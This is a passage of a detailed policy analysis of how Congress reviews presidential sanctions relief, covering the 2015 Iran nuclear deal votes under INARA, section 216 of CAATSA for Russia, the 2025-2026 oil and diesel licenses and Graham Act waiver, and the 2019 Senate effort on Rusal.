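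The Senate used an unrelated measure on health coverage for veterans, listed in the Congressional Record's *Hire More Heroes Act of 2015* (2015). Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, offered an amendment that turned it into a disapproval resolution, then asked for a final vote by simple majority. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, refused and proposed a 60-vote threshold instead, which McConnell refused. The exchange appears in Senate Democrats' *3:45pm cloture vote on McConnell substitute amendment #2640 (Iran resolution of disapproval)*. The resolution would fail under either of Reid's options, but McConnell's simple-majority vote would have sent it to the House and perhaps to Obama's desk.

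| Date | Roll call | Question | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Senate 264 | End debate on disapproval | 58–42 | Failed, 60 needed |
| September 10 | House 492 | Declare that Obama had not submitted the full agreement | 245–186 | Passed, without legal force |
| September 11 | House 493 | Approve the deal | 162–269 | Failed |
| September 11 | House 494 | Forbid sanctions relief until January 21, 2017 | 247–186 | Passed, never became law |
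| September 15 | Senate 265 | End debate on disapproval | 56–42 | Failed, 60 needed |
| September 17 | Senate 267 | End debate on disapproval | 56–42 | Failed, 60 needed |

Human Rights Voices' *S.Amdt. 2640, For second time, Senate denies up/down vote on Iran deal* (2015) lists the 42 senators, who include five of the bill's original sponsors: Tim Kaine, Joe Donnelly, Heidi Heitkamp, Bill Nelson and Angus King. These five had helped write a law giving Congress a vote on the deal, then voted to stop the Senate from holding it. They could reply that the Senate ordinarily requires 60 votes and that the law did not change this. But a member who supports review in principle may still prefer to spare a president of their own party from having to issue a veto.

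McConnell tried once more before the deadline, proposing an amendment to forbid sanctions relief unless Iran freed four American prisoners and recognized Israel, according to Senate Democrats' *Cloture on Iran nuclear resolution of disapproval not invoked*. Iran would never have accepted the second condition, so the amendment was presumably meant to make Democrats cast an unpleasant vote. Democrats blocked both the amendment and the resolution of disapproval on September 17.

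An expedited procedure would have forced Obama to use his veto but would not have changed the outcome, because neither chamber had the two-thirds majority needed to override him. The 58 senators were nine votes short, and the 269 House members who voted against approval made up 62 percent of those voting.

The House never voted on disapproval. Its bill to delay sanctions relief until the day after Obama left office would have needed his signature or a veto override. Republican leaders held the approval vote knowing that it would fail. The vote put Democrats on record in favor of the deal and showed how many members supported and opposed it, but had no effect on whether Obama could proceed.

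### The missing side agreements

The first House vote in the table came from a dispute over documents. Iran and the IAEA had made separate arrangements about inspections and Iran's past nuclear work. Obama did not send these to Congress, and Kerry denied having seen them, according to a news report that Jonas and Davidson cite. The House declared on September 10 that Obama's submission was incomplete and that the review period had therefore not started.

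If the House was right, Obama would have broken the law by granting any sanctions relief, because INARA bans relief until the president has submitted the agreement and the review period has passed.

Jonas and Davidson think the law's text weakens the House's position, because it covers agreements that include the United States, which was not a party to Iran's arrangements with the IAEA. Eugene Kontorovich, a law professor whom they cite, drew the opposite conclusion from INARA's exception for a joint statement that Iran and the European Union made in April 2015. The United States was not a party to that statement either, so he reasoned that the exception would have been unnecessary unless the law otherwise covered such documents.

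Kontorovich seems to have the stronger argument. Once an agreement qualifies, the definition adds "side agreements" and "any related agreements" without requiring the United States to be a party to each one. Corker also said at the April meeting that the review period would start only when the president had presented all the materials, and Cardin agreed.

None of this had any practical effect, because the House had passed a simple resolution, which the Senate never considers and which binds nobody outside the House. The Congressional Research Service noted that the resolution also did not account for the five-day deadline for submitting the documents, which had long passed. Jonas and Davidson expect that a court would dismiss a lawsuit by members of Congress, probably as a political question. The president decides what to submit, and if he leaves something out, Congress needs a new law to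 respond.

Jonas and Davidson find the same problem in President Joe Biden's attempt to rejoin the deal. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, expected the administration to argue that a return was not a new agreement and that Congress had already reviewed the old one. Representative Michael McCaul and other Republicans answered that years of Iranian violations had made it impossible to return to the same deal. The United States never rejoined, so nobody had to settle whether a return would count as a new agreement.

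In April 2024, the House took up the *Iran Sanctions Relief Review Act of 2023* (Congressional Record, 2024), which would have subjected actions ending or waiving Iran sanctions to congressional review. Such a rule would avoid the argument over what counts as an agreement, because the relief itself would trigger the review. INARA has no expiry date, and its definition of an agreement mattered again in June 2026, when President Donald Trump announced a new deal with Iran.

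### Certification and the American exit

The president's duties under INARA continue after the review period. He must give Congress credible information about a possible significant breach within 10 days of receiving it, then decide within another 30 days whether it amounts to a material breach. Every 180 days he must also report to Congress on Iran's nuclear work, missiles, banks, human rights record and support for terrorism.

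The president must also decide every 90 days whether he can certify four things. Iran must be fully carrying out the agreement, must not have left a material breach uncured, and must not have taken any action that could significantly advance a weapons program. Suspending sanctions must also be "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran has done and vital to American national security.

If the president doesn't certify, or if he reports an uncured material breach, the party leaders in either chamber have 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions. INARA prescribes the bill's title and nearly all of its text. A committee that does nothing loses control of the bill after 10 legislative days in the House or 10 session days in the Senate. Debate lasts two hours in the House and 10 in the Senate, and nobody can amend the bill. The Senate can pass it by a simple majority without a cloture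 vote, but the president can still veto it.

This gave opponents of the deal a much easier route than they had in 2015, if the president was on their side. In October 2017, Trump declined to certify, citing the "appropriate and proportionate" test, which didn't require him to show that Iran had broken the deal. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, was unlikely to veto a bill that restored the sanctions. But Congress let the 60 days pass without restoring them.

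Critics could safely oppose the deal in 2015 because Obama had the votes to protect it. In late 2017, when a vote might have ended the deal, they did not hold one. Some may have thought that leaving would be worse than staying now that Iran had received much of its relief, or they may have preferred to let Trump decide. Either way, the 2015 vote totals probably overstate how many members were ready to end the deal themselves.

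The United States stayed in the deal after Trump failed to certify. He kept renewing the waivers, and Iran kept getting the relief. In May 2018 he withdrew from the deal. He could do this without Congress by no longer renewing the temporary waivers and by reissuing the executive orders that Obama had revoked. INARA required no report beforehand and gave Congress no period in which to object.

INARA restricted a president's power to give Iran sanctions relief but not his power to withdraw it. Its sponsors intended this, because they distrusted Iran and worried that a president would concede too much. Obama had to wait 60 days and defend the deal in Congress, but Trump could later abandon it on his own authority. A law copied from INARA and applied to an agreement with a rival to limit AI could slow a president who wanted to accept the limits, but it would not stop a later president from dropping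 them.

Passing the review under INARA did not make the deal more durable, because Congress had not approved it and the next president inherited only a political commitment. Iran and the other governments could see this from the act itself. Obama did not have the votes for a treaty, which would have been somewhat harder to leave, at least politically, or for a statute ending the sanctions, which would have forced Trump to find other legal grounds for reimposing them.

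### Whether the law helped the deal

Jonas and Davidson mainly argue that INARA made it easier for Obama to do what the Constitution's treaty clause was supposed to prevent. A deal that would have needed 67 senators as a treaty could survive with the support of 34. They also argue that the review, which they call a "show trial", lent a mere political commitment the legitimacy of a treaty, and that presidents will submit fewer treaties if laws like this one give them political cover.

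The comparison with a treaty fairly describes what Congress lost, but INARA did not cause that loss. Jonas and Davidson acknowledge that Congress can't force a president to submit an agreement as a treaty, and that without INARA, opponents of the deal would have had to pass a new law restoring the sanctions and override a veto. That would have required the same two-thirds majority they needed under INARA. The burden was already on opponents because Congress had written broad waivers into the sanctions laws years earlier.

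Jonas and Davidson suggest that many members may not have understood this when they voted for the bill. Some may not have, but Johnson had explained the numbers to the Foreign Relations Committee in April, weeks before the Senate vote, and no one there told him he was wrong.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. There was little sign that review had given the deal legitimacy in September 2015, when 58 senators tried to disapprove it and the House voted down a bill to approve it. Trump did not treat the deal as binding either. But people remember that a deal passed its review and forget how. Jonas and Davidson, two of INARA's sharpest critics, refer to the deal that Congress "reviewed and approved", though Congress did not approve it. If they can make that mistake, a president defending his deal will find it easy to claim that Congress approved it.

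The Senate voted only on whether to end debate, so former committee aides Lester Munson and Jamil Jaffer were too generous when they defended the law on the ground that Congress got "a real vote on the deal". Still, each senator's position was public. Because of the law, Congress also received the text, the annexes and a formal assessment of verification within five days. The president could otherwise have withheld them. Congress did not receive the IAEA documents, which was a serious omission, but members knew enough about them to complain, partly because the law had given them something specific to demand.

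### What the review cost Obama

The wait itself put almost no burden on Obama. Under the deal's own terms, it took effect on October 18, 2015, 90 days after the Security Council endorsed it. Even if Congress had used every extension in INARA, the ban on relief would have ended on October 9. Iran did not get the main sanctions relief until January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that it had cut back its nuclear program. The negotiators knew about INARA when they set the schedule, and may have left room for it.

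The wait could have been a bigger problem for Biden. Rademaker estimated that his administration would need about a month to prepare its documents before the 30-day review, and that Iran might demand compensation for the delay. The 30 days can overlap with a congressional recess, since the 60-day exception applied only to the summer of 2015, so a president who timed the submission well could leave Congress very little time to act.

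The review made the deal politically harder for Obama, who spent the summer seeking votes in his own party for an agreement he had designed to take effect without a vote in Congress. He also made some promises to get those votes. In August he wrote to Representative Jerrold Nadler, an undecided New York Democrat, with assurances about enforcing other sanctions on Iran and strengthening Israel's security, and Nadler then backed the deal.

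Obama did not change the deal. Reagan could drop the Stingers from the 1986 arms sale because he only had to persuade the buyer, whereas Obama would have had to reopen an agreement among seven governments and the European Union. By the time Congress saw the text, he could say that the only choice was to accept or reject it. If the review influenced the terms at all, it did so before July, while American negotiators could still tell Iran that a weak deal would not get through Congress. Cardin thought the bill would strengthen Obama's negotiating position in that way, but the White House had predicted the opposite. The talks survived the bill's passage, so the White House's worst fears were wrong, but nobody has shown that Iran gave up anything because of the bill.

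## Section 216 of the 2017 Russia sanctions law

Two years after INARA, Congress applied the same model to Russia. Section 216 of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) requires the president to report planned sanctions relief for Russia and wait at least 30 days before granting it. The relief triggers the review whether or not it is part of an agreement. But the section covers only the sanctions it lists, and most of the sanctions the United States has imposed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 aren't on the list. In 2026, Trump eased several of the newer sanctions with no visible waiting period.

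### Why Congress wrote it

On February 8, 2017, less than three weeks after Trump took office, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would have given Congress four months to review any plan to ease sanctions on Russia. Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, was one of its authors. Lindsey Graham, a Republican who backed the bill, said Russia had to earn sanctions relief, according to Azatutyun's *Սենատորները ցանկանում են սահմանափակել Թրամփի իրավունքները ՌԴ-ի դեմ պատժամիջոցները վերացնելու հարցում*.

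The bill did not pass by itself, but its name, the Russia Sanctions Review Act, appears in the text of section 216. Supporters got a better chance in June, after news outlets reported that the administration had considered ending the Russia sanctions on its own and that career State Department officials had blocked the attempt. Sanction Law's *Congress Seeks Review Process for Sanctions Easing. Precedent for the Future?* recounts that Senate Democrats threatened to delay an Iran sanctions bill unless Republicans agreed to add measures on Russia. Mitch McConnell then offered a Russia amendment on behalf of the leaders of two committees, including Bob Corker and Ben Cardin, who had negotiated INARA.

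The Senate adopted the amendment on June 14 by 97 votes to 2. In July, the House passed the final law 419 to 3 and the Senate passed it 98 to 2. So few members voted against the law that Trump could not realistically have stopped it with a veto.

Blanc and Weiss (2019), in *U.S. Sanctions on Russia*, found it hard to recall a precedent for such a wide gap between a president, his own career officials and influential members of Congress on an important security question. That distrust explains the size of the vote, but it doesn't show how the same members would vote on a particular act of relief if a president of their own party asked for their support.

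### Trump's constitutional objection

Trump signed the law on August 2, 2017, but called it significantly flawed in a signing statement, a document explaining how a president interprets a new law. His objection to section 216 concerned the extra days that follow a vote of disapproval. If both chambers pass a resolution, the president must wait 12 days from its passage, and if he vetoes it, 10 days from the veto. Trump argued that this let Congress extend the wait without making a law, contrary to *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 decision against the legislative veto. He did not dispute that Congress could make him report and wait 30 days, and he said he expected to observe the longer periods anyway.

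Trump's signature on the law that contains the extra days isn't enough to justify letting a later vote in Congress trigger them. The legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in Chadha also rested on a law that a president had signed.

A better reply is that the extra days only delay sanctions relief, whereas the House vote against Chadha was final. Existing sanctions stay in place for at most 22 more days while the president and then Congress consider the resolution. The 12-day hold roughly matches the time the Constitution gives a president to act on any bill, and he can limit the total extra wait to 12 days by vetoing the resolution within two days of its passage.

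The dispute remains theoretical because no disapproval resolution under section 216 has passed both chambers. A drafter could avoid it by setting a flat review period of 52 days, the sum of 30, 12 and 10. The delay would then not depend on any vote, but presidents would have to wait 52 days even for relief that nobody opposed.

### What the president must report

The U.S. Code's *Congressional review of certain actions relating to sanctions* (2019) sets out three actions that a president must report before he takes them:

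- ending any of the listed sanctions
- waiving listed sanctions for a particular person, which in sanctions law includes a company
- taking a licensing action that "significantly alters" US foreign policy toward Russia

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, can issue a license to a single applicant or a general license that anyone may use. Routine licenses that don't significantly alter policy need no report.

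The report must describe the action and the reasons for it, and state whether the president intends a significant change in policy toward Russia. If he does, he must also describe the change, its expected effect on national security, and the original purpose of the sanctions. Unlike INARA, Section 216 doesn't require him to certify that the relief is wise or that anyone can verify Russia's compliance with a deal.

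The report goes to party leaders and to the banking and foreign affairs committees of both chambers. If the president says he intends a significant change, the foreign affairs committees should hold hearings. If he says he doesn't, the banking committees should hold them, and may ask for the missing information on national security and the purpose of the sanctions. Both kinds of report start the same review period.

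Section 216 has no emergency exception like the one for arms sales. A president who wants to ease listed sanctions on Russia immediately has to argue that the section doesn't cover the action. Section 216 therefore depends more on its definitions than the arms sales law does.

### How long the wait can last

The review period lasts 30 calendar days, starting on the day the president submits the report, or 60 days if he submits it between July 10 and September 7. Unlike INARA's summer extension, this one applies every year.

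The longest continuous delay is 82 days. It occurs when a report is submitted in the summer window, a disapproval resolution passes the second chamber on the last day of the review period, and the president vetoes it on the last day of the 12-day hold. The calendar below shows the longest delay for a report submitted on September 7, 2026, and for one submitted a day later.

| | Report on September 7 | Report on September 8 |
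|---|---|---|
| Last day of the review period | November 5 (60 days) | October 7 (30 days) |
| Earliest relief if Congress does nothing | November 6 | October 8 |
| Last day of the 12-day hold, if both chambers have passed disapproval by the end of the review period | November 17 | October 19 |
| Last day of the 10-day hold, if the president vetoes at the end of the 12-day hold | November 27 | October 29 |
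| Earliest relief after both holds | November 28 | October 30 |
| Total wait | 82 days | 52 days |

A president who waits one day in September can grant the relief 29 days sooner. Congress could have avoided this by shortening the extension gradually as the summer ended.

The two holds start at the vote and the veto, not at the end of the review period, so a resolution that passes in the first week adds nothing to the wait. Its supporters gain the most time by passing it at the last moment. They also have to send it to the White House immediately, because the president's constitutional time limit for signing or vetoing it starts only when he receives it. If the paperwork takes a few days, the 12-day hold could expire before his time runs out, and he could then grant the relief without having acted on the resolution.

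### Which steps Congress expedited

Only the majority and minority leaders of each chamber, or the Senate leaders' designees, can introduce a resolution of approval or disapproval under section 216. The rules then speed up most steps.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Committee, in the chamber where the resolution starts | Loses control of the resolution after 10 calendar days |
| House committee, for a resolution from the Senate | Loses control after 2 calendar days |
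| Taking up the resolution in the Senate | Simple majority, with no debate on the motion |
| Senate debate on the resolution | No limit |
| House debate on a resolution from the Senate | 2 hours |
| Senate debate on a veto | 10 hours |

Section 216's main weakness is that it doesn't limit Senate debate on the resolution. A simple majority can bring the resolution to the Senate floor, but supporters must then win a cloture vote to end debate. That requirement decided the 2019 vote on relief for the Russian aluminum company Rusal. Congress limited debate on vetoes in the same section, so it probably left out this limit deliberately.

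Section 216 still gives senators a stronger way to force a vote than INARA does. In 2015, the Senate voted on disapproval only because McConnell, as majority leader, wanted it to. Under section 216, a minority leader can introduce a resolution, wait 10 days and get a recorded vote on whether to take it up, even if the majority leader objects. The House rules are weaker because they let members force a vote only on a resolution that the Senate has passed. If a resolution starts in the House, members can only force it out of committee.

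### The sanctions that section 216 misses

The section lists the sanctions in CAATSA, in two 2014 laws on Ukraine, and in Obama-era executive orders that CAATSA wrote into law. It also covers access to two Russian government compounds in Maryland and New York, which Obama had ordered the Russians to vacate in December 2016.

The list doesn't include Executive Order 14024, in which President Joe Biden declared a new national emergency over Russia in April 2021. The Treasury has since issued most of its Russia sanctions under that order, according to *On Crimea and Russia Sanctions Relief, Congress Has Leverage* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favors tough sanctions. *No Oil Profits for Enemies (NOPE) Act*, from Senator Gallego's office, puts the number of designations since the 2022 invasion in the thousands.

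Trump has relied on the same order, Executive Order 14024. On October 22, 2025, his administration sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, for operating in the energy sector. The Treasury statement in Townhall's *US Treasury Sanctions Russian Oil Companies Over Ukraine War* (2025) cites only that order as authority. Although these were among the heaviest sanctions of his second term, section 216 did not require him to notify Congress before lifting them.

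Biden's officials narrowed this gap before leaving office by designating hundreds of Russian people and companies under Executive Order 13662, one of the older orders on the list, presumably to bring them under review. Some of these already faced sanctions under other orders. A president couldn't lift all sanctions on those designated, who include Russia's biggest banks and companies in the energy and defense sectors, without sending Congress a report.

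The wording on licenses may narrow the gap further. The clauses on ending and waiving sanctions refer to the list, but the clause on licenses doesn't. Read literally, it requires a report on any license that significantly alters policy toward Russia, whichever order the sanctions are based on. An administration could argue that Congress meant the whole section to cover only the listed sanctions, or that a particular license doesn't significantly alter policy, a judgment the section initially leaves to the president.

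In September 2026, Congress wrote the newer orders into statute through the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act. According to Legal 500's *Graham Act Codifies Russia Sanctions, But Presidential Waiver Defers Most Risk* (2026), this limits the president's ability to revoke them alone. But section 216 covers only the orders that CAATSA codified, so codifying the newer ones in a separate law doesn't bring them under it. The Graham Act has its own review period, but it is unclear whether that protects the older designations under these orders.

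### Relief for Russia in 2025 and 2026

A week after sanctioning Rosneft, the Treasury issued a general license for two of the company's German subsidiaries, valid until April 29, 2026. Sawt Beirut's *أمريكا تصدر ترخيصاً عاماً للأصول الألمانية لشركة روسنفت الروسية* cites a Bloomberg report that this gave the German government six months to settle who would own the business. The license was a limited accommodation for an ally and hardly a change of policy toward Russia.

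The war with Iran led to broader relief. On March 12, 2026, OFAC issued General License 134, which for one month allowed the sale of sanctioned Russian oil already loaded onto ships. FDD's *Russia Sanctions Relief Offers Moscow a Windfall, Little Relief to Energy Markets* (2026) criticized the license for enriching Moscow while doing little to ease energy markets. The administration issued more than one of these 30-day authorizations, according to Mint's *Trump-Putin diesel deal*.

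On October 9, less than four weeks before the midterm elections, Trump announced that Russian President Vladimir Putin had agreed to supply diesel. The deal began with 300,000 tons and could reach 4.8 million. A general license, valid until April 7, 2027, allowed the sales and the import of the fuel into the United States. Fischler notes in *Senators blast Trump's import of Russian diesel as illegal* that Trump presented the deal as a way to lower prices and did not announce any Russian concession on Ukraine.

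None of the public accounts of these licenses mentions a report under section 216, though committees needn't publish the reports they receive. The dates are better evidence that there was no report. To issue the March license after a 30-day wait, Trump would have had to report it by February 10, probably before the oil shock it was supposed to ease. He would have had to report the diesel license by September 9. On October 11, a bipartisan group of senators complained that the administration had neither consulted Congress nor submitted an explanation, according to The Straits Times' *US senators want Trump to reverse course on Russia diesel*. They were referring to a different law, but one of them, Jeanne Shaheen, is the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, which would have received a section 216 report.

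So the administration almost certainly didn't observe a review period for the diesel license. The licensing clause determines whether it had to. The administration could plausibly describe the March license as a brief exception for cargo already at sea. The October license is harder to defend, because it lasted six months, followed a call between the two presidents, and permitted the first Russian diesel imports since a 2022 ban. On any ordinary reading, that looks like a significant change of policy.

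The senators cited the 2022 ban on Russian energy imports, which had passed the Senate unanimously and the House 413 to 9. It lets a president end the ban only after consulting Congress and certifying several conditions, including that Russia has withdrawn from Ukraine and poses no immediate military threat to NATO. The text in the U.S. Code also lets Congress disapprove the certification by joint resolution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that existing law allowed the deal and that members of Congress who disagreed were wrong. The dispute shows that a review procedure can do little if the president denies that the law applies to him and nobody makes him follow it.

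On October 16, Trump also waived the new sanctions and tariffs in the Graham Act, two days before they were due to take effect. The Senate had passed the bill 86 to 11, enough to override a veto, but the act lets the president waive the measures as soon as he certifies that doing so is in the national interest and sends Congress an explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026), which analyzed the Senate-passed version, he faces a 30-day review and a possible disapproval vote only if he ends the measures permanently. He has little reason to do that, because his waiver has no expiry date, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Trump Administration Waives New Russia Sanctions And Tariffs Under Graham Act* (2026).

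Congress had considered closing that route. An earlier draft let the president suspend the main tariffs for up to 180 days but required Congress to approve any extension. haqqin.az's *Трамп готов поддержать санкции против России при одном условии* reported in July 2025, citing Politico, that the White House wanted the requirement removed and demanded full waiver powers. The final law doesn't require such a vote, which the administration evidently thought would constrain it.

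Republicans objected publicly to the waiver. Senator John Cornyn said Graham "would be appalled", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's decision to waive Russian sanctions outrages Congress* (2026). But Congress was away until after the election and could do little. The senators' protest against the diesel deal five days earlier hadn't stopped Trump from going further. Some Republicans supported him on the diesel deal, including John Barrasso, who in 2015 had tried to make INARA tougher on Obama.

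### The NOPE Act and the Keating amendment

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had already tried to close the gap in section 216. They introduced the *No Oil Profits for Enemies Act of 2026*, or NOPE Act, on April 28, after the first oil licenses. The bill would extend section 216 to every executive order that addresses the emergency declared in Executive Order 14024. Removing Rosneft from the sanctions list, for example, would require a report to Congress and a waiting period.

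The bill would also require a report on any action, including a license, that applies the covered sanctions to Russian energy. The president could no longer avoid the report by calling an energy license routine. The requirement would last until the secretary of state certified that Russia had ended the war and credibly committed to a just settlement that included compensation for Ukraine.

Three exceptions would let energy relief take effect without the initial wait, though the president would still have to report it. They cover the safety of a ship's crew, emergency repairs or environmental protection involving a ship, and an "urgent need" to reduce economic harm in a country other than Russia or the United States. The last exception is broad and would probably have covered the license for Rosneft's German subsidiaries. An administration could also have tried to use it for General License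 134 by pointing to foreign buyers short of oil. The exception would be harder to use for diesel intended to lower American prices.

The bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee and had not advanced further by May, according to The Lobby News' *A bill to amend the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act* (2026). On June 23, Representative William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the same terms as an amendment to a larger House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Filing an amendment is only a request for the Rules Committee to allow a floor vote, and there is no sign that this one became law.

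The House did pass another version, the Ukraine Support Act, by 226 votes to 195 on June 4. Supporters had gathered the 218 signatures needed to bring it to the floor over the Speaker's objections, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Section 321 of the bill creates a review of Russia sanctions relief with the same 30- and 60-day periods, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 2913*. The bill then went onto the Senate calendar. The House vote fell far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Trump could block the bill even if the Senate passed it. A president has reason to veto a law that would restrict him, and Congress overcame that problem in 2017 only because almost nobody in either party sided with Trump.

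The Gallego and Keating proposals would extend congressional review to sanctions based on executive orders, but not to the sanctions and tariffs created by the Graham Act, which Trump's October waiver covered. Congress would probably have to amend that act separately to put such a waiver under review.

### Whether wider review would hamper a peace settlement

The main objection to wider coverage is that sanctions relief is one of the few things the United States can offer Russia for ending the war. The Kyiv Independent's *Trump faces bipartisan pushback over possible Russia sanctions relief* reports that relief is among Moscow's main objectives and that some American officials see it as an incentive for a ceasefire. If Congress could block the relief after Russia had agreed to stop fighting, Russia might demand more in return or refuse to move first. Blanc and Weiss also warned in 2019 against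 letting congressional activism undermine unity with American allies, who would have to coordinate their own relief with Washington's.

The delay is unlikely to prevent a full settlement. Negotiators could schedule the relief to begin after the review, as in the 2015 Iran deal, and opponents would struggle to override a veto. A quick exchange would be more difficult. In September 2026, the administration was reportedly considering relief in return for Russia's release of political prisoners, and Russia may not want to free them a month before it gets anything. The exceptions in the NOPE Act wouldn't help, because they apply only to energy.

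The NOPE Act's condition for ending the energy rule could also remain unmet after the war ends, because to stop the fighting, Ukraine might accept a settlement without compensation. The president would then still have to send Congress a report every time he eased energy sanctions. Requiring a settlement that Ukraine's government accepts would avoid this. The Graham Act already uses that test, along with an end to hostilities, for ending its tariffs on Russian goods.

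Supporters of review think it could improve the terms of a settlement. FDD argued in 2025 that members of Congress should tell Trump and Moscow that they would allow sanctions relief only for a good deal, with security guarantees for Ukraine and an automatic return of sanctions if Russia attacked again. This overstates Congress's power, because it could rarely override a veto. But the prospect of a hostile vote could help an American negotiator, as Cardin hoped in 2015.

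The peace argument also doesn't fit the largest relief Trump granted. The administration cited fuel prices to justify the oil and diesel licenses, and neither depended on Russia agreeing to a ceasefire. If Trump had reported the diesel license on October 9 and observed the 30-day period, he couldn't have issued it until November 8, five days after the midterm elections. That delay would have removed much of the license's political value even without a vote in Congress.

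## The 2019 Senate effort to keep sanctions on Rusal

In January 2019, senators used section 216 to try to stop the Treasury from lifting sanctions on Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminum producers, and two related Russian companies. They had a majority, 57 to 42, but needed 60 votes to end debate, so the effort failed. The House voted 362 to 53 against the relief the next day. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on January 27, and President Trump never had to use his veto.

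### The sanctions of April 2018

On April 6, 2018, the U.S. Treasury Department sanctioned seven Russian businessmen, 12 companies they owned or controlled, and 17 senior officials. Its *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities* cited Russia's occupation of Crimea, the violence in eastern Ukraine and Russian support for the Syrian government. The Treasury acted under pressure from Congress, the Kyiv Post reported in *US announces new sanctions*.

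One of the businessmen was Oleg Deripaska, a close associate of President Vladimir Putin. He owned about 70 percent of En+, a holding company that controlled Rusal and wholly owned EuroSibEnergo, a power company. The Treasury added all three companies to its sanctions list because of their ties to him.

Rusal was the world's second-largest aluminum producer, and aluminum prices soared in the weeks after it was sanctioned. Its subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and Guinea would have faced closure if OFAC hadn't issued general licenses that let them keep operating. The Treasury described this shock in its later report to Congress, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*. It also said that the companies had not been its main target, so it had its own reasons to look for a way to lift the sanctions.

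The Russian companies and some European governments lobbied for months for sanctions relief, according to The Moscow Times' *Senate Backs End to Sanctions on Firms Tied to Deripaska* (2019). Ireland was worried about jobs at Aughinish Alumina, a Rusal plant. In the Congressional Record's *Disapproving the President's Proposal to Take an Action*, Senator Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican, said that Sweden, a large buyer of Rusal's metal, had called him and complained, "You all are killing us."

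### The terms for delisting

The companies petitioned OFAC to take them off the sanctions list. Lord Gregory Barker, a former British energy minister, led their side in eight months of negotiations, which ended with a binding agreement that would last as long as Deripaska himself remained under sanctions.

| | Before | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Deripaska's stake in En+ | About 70% | 44.95% |
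| Independent directors of En+ | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Independent directors of Rusal | 6 of 18 | 8 of 14 |

Deripaska's stake in En+ would fall in three ways. VTB, a Russian state bank, would take shares that he had pledged as collateral for debts. The Swiss trading company Glencore would exchange its Rusal shares for a stake in En+. Deripaska would also donate a block of shares to a charitable foundation. He could not receive cash for any of these shares, and his future dividends would go into a blocked account.

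The agreement also let him vote no more than 35 percent of En+'s shares. A trust would vote the rest of his stake the same way as the majority of the other shareholders' shares. Independent outsiders would vote the shares held by VTB and by several people with family or professional ties to him. He could nominate up to four directors at En+ and none at Rusal. Rusal's chairman, Matthias Warnig, had to leave.

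En+ and Rusal promised OFAC monthly certifications, quarterly reports and the minutes of their board meetings. If they broke the agreement, OFAC could put them back on the sanctions list. Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, compared this to a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company avoids trial as long as it keeps its promises.

### Thirty days over Christmas

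OFAC sent Congress its report on December 19, 2018, stating that the delisting was "not intended to significantly alter U.S. foreign policy". Under section 216, that wording gave the banking committees the lead and meant that the Treasury didn't have to assess the effect on national security unless those committees asked.

The 30-day review period spanned two Congresses. A resolution introduced in December would have died when the old Congress ended on January 3, and one introduced in the new Congress had to spend 10 days in committee before senators could force it out. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, introduced S.J. Res. 2 in early January. He said he hadn't decided whether Congress should block the deal, but that waiting longer would leave no time for a vote. He brought the measure to the floor on January 15, with two days left in the review period.

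Much of the government had also shut down in December in a dispute over a border wall, and the new House committees were not yet organized. Eliot Engel, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in a speech that the timing led him to believe that the administration was "trying to jam this decision through" (Congressional Record, *Disapproval of President's Proposal Relating to Application of Certain Sanctions*, 2019).

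The Treasury had a more ordinary reason for the date. The 30 days would end on January 18, three days before the companies' general licenses expired, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Begins Process to Delist Oligarch*. If the Treasury had sent the report after Christmas, the licenses would have expired before the 30 days ended. However, OFAC had set the expiry date itself and already extended the licenses in early December, so it could have given Congress more time by extending them again. It extended them on January 16, but only to January 28, according to Willkie's *OFAC extends time for RUSAL and others* (2019).

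Section 216 gives Congress 60 days to review a report that arrives in the summer, but it makes no allowance for Christmas or the start of a new Congress. A president who wants as little scrutiny as possible can submit a report in the same two weeks of any even-numbered year.

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin defended the deal before a House committee the week before the votes, according to RFE/RL (2019). He also lobbied Republicans not to block it (Washington Examiner, *Republicans join Democrats to rebuke Trump on Russia sanction relief*, 2019). Senate aides told Reuters that Treasury officials had repeatedly approached senators and their staff. The officials argued that the deal would still punish Deripaska without harming companies in the United States and Europe.

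### The votes of January 2019

On January 15, Schumer moved to take up the resolution. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, called it a "political stunt" and moved to set Schumer's motion aside. He lost 42 to 57, and the Senate then agreed to take up the resolution by 57 to 42. Section 216 worked as intended at this stage, because under ordinary rules McConnell could have kept the measure off the floor.

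Eleven Republicans voted with the Democrats: John Boozman, Susan Collins, Tom Cotton, Steve Daines, Cory Gardner, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy, Martha McSally, Jerry Moran, Marco Rubio and Ben Sasse. Collins said Deripaska would "maintain significant control given his ties to Putin", and Hawley said he was "still in working control", according to The Bulwark's *What the Republican Split on the Deripaska Sanctions Vote Reveals*.

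The leaders agreed to hold the cloture vote the next day, as the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2019) notes. Without that agreement, the vote would have come on January 17, the last day Congress had to act.

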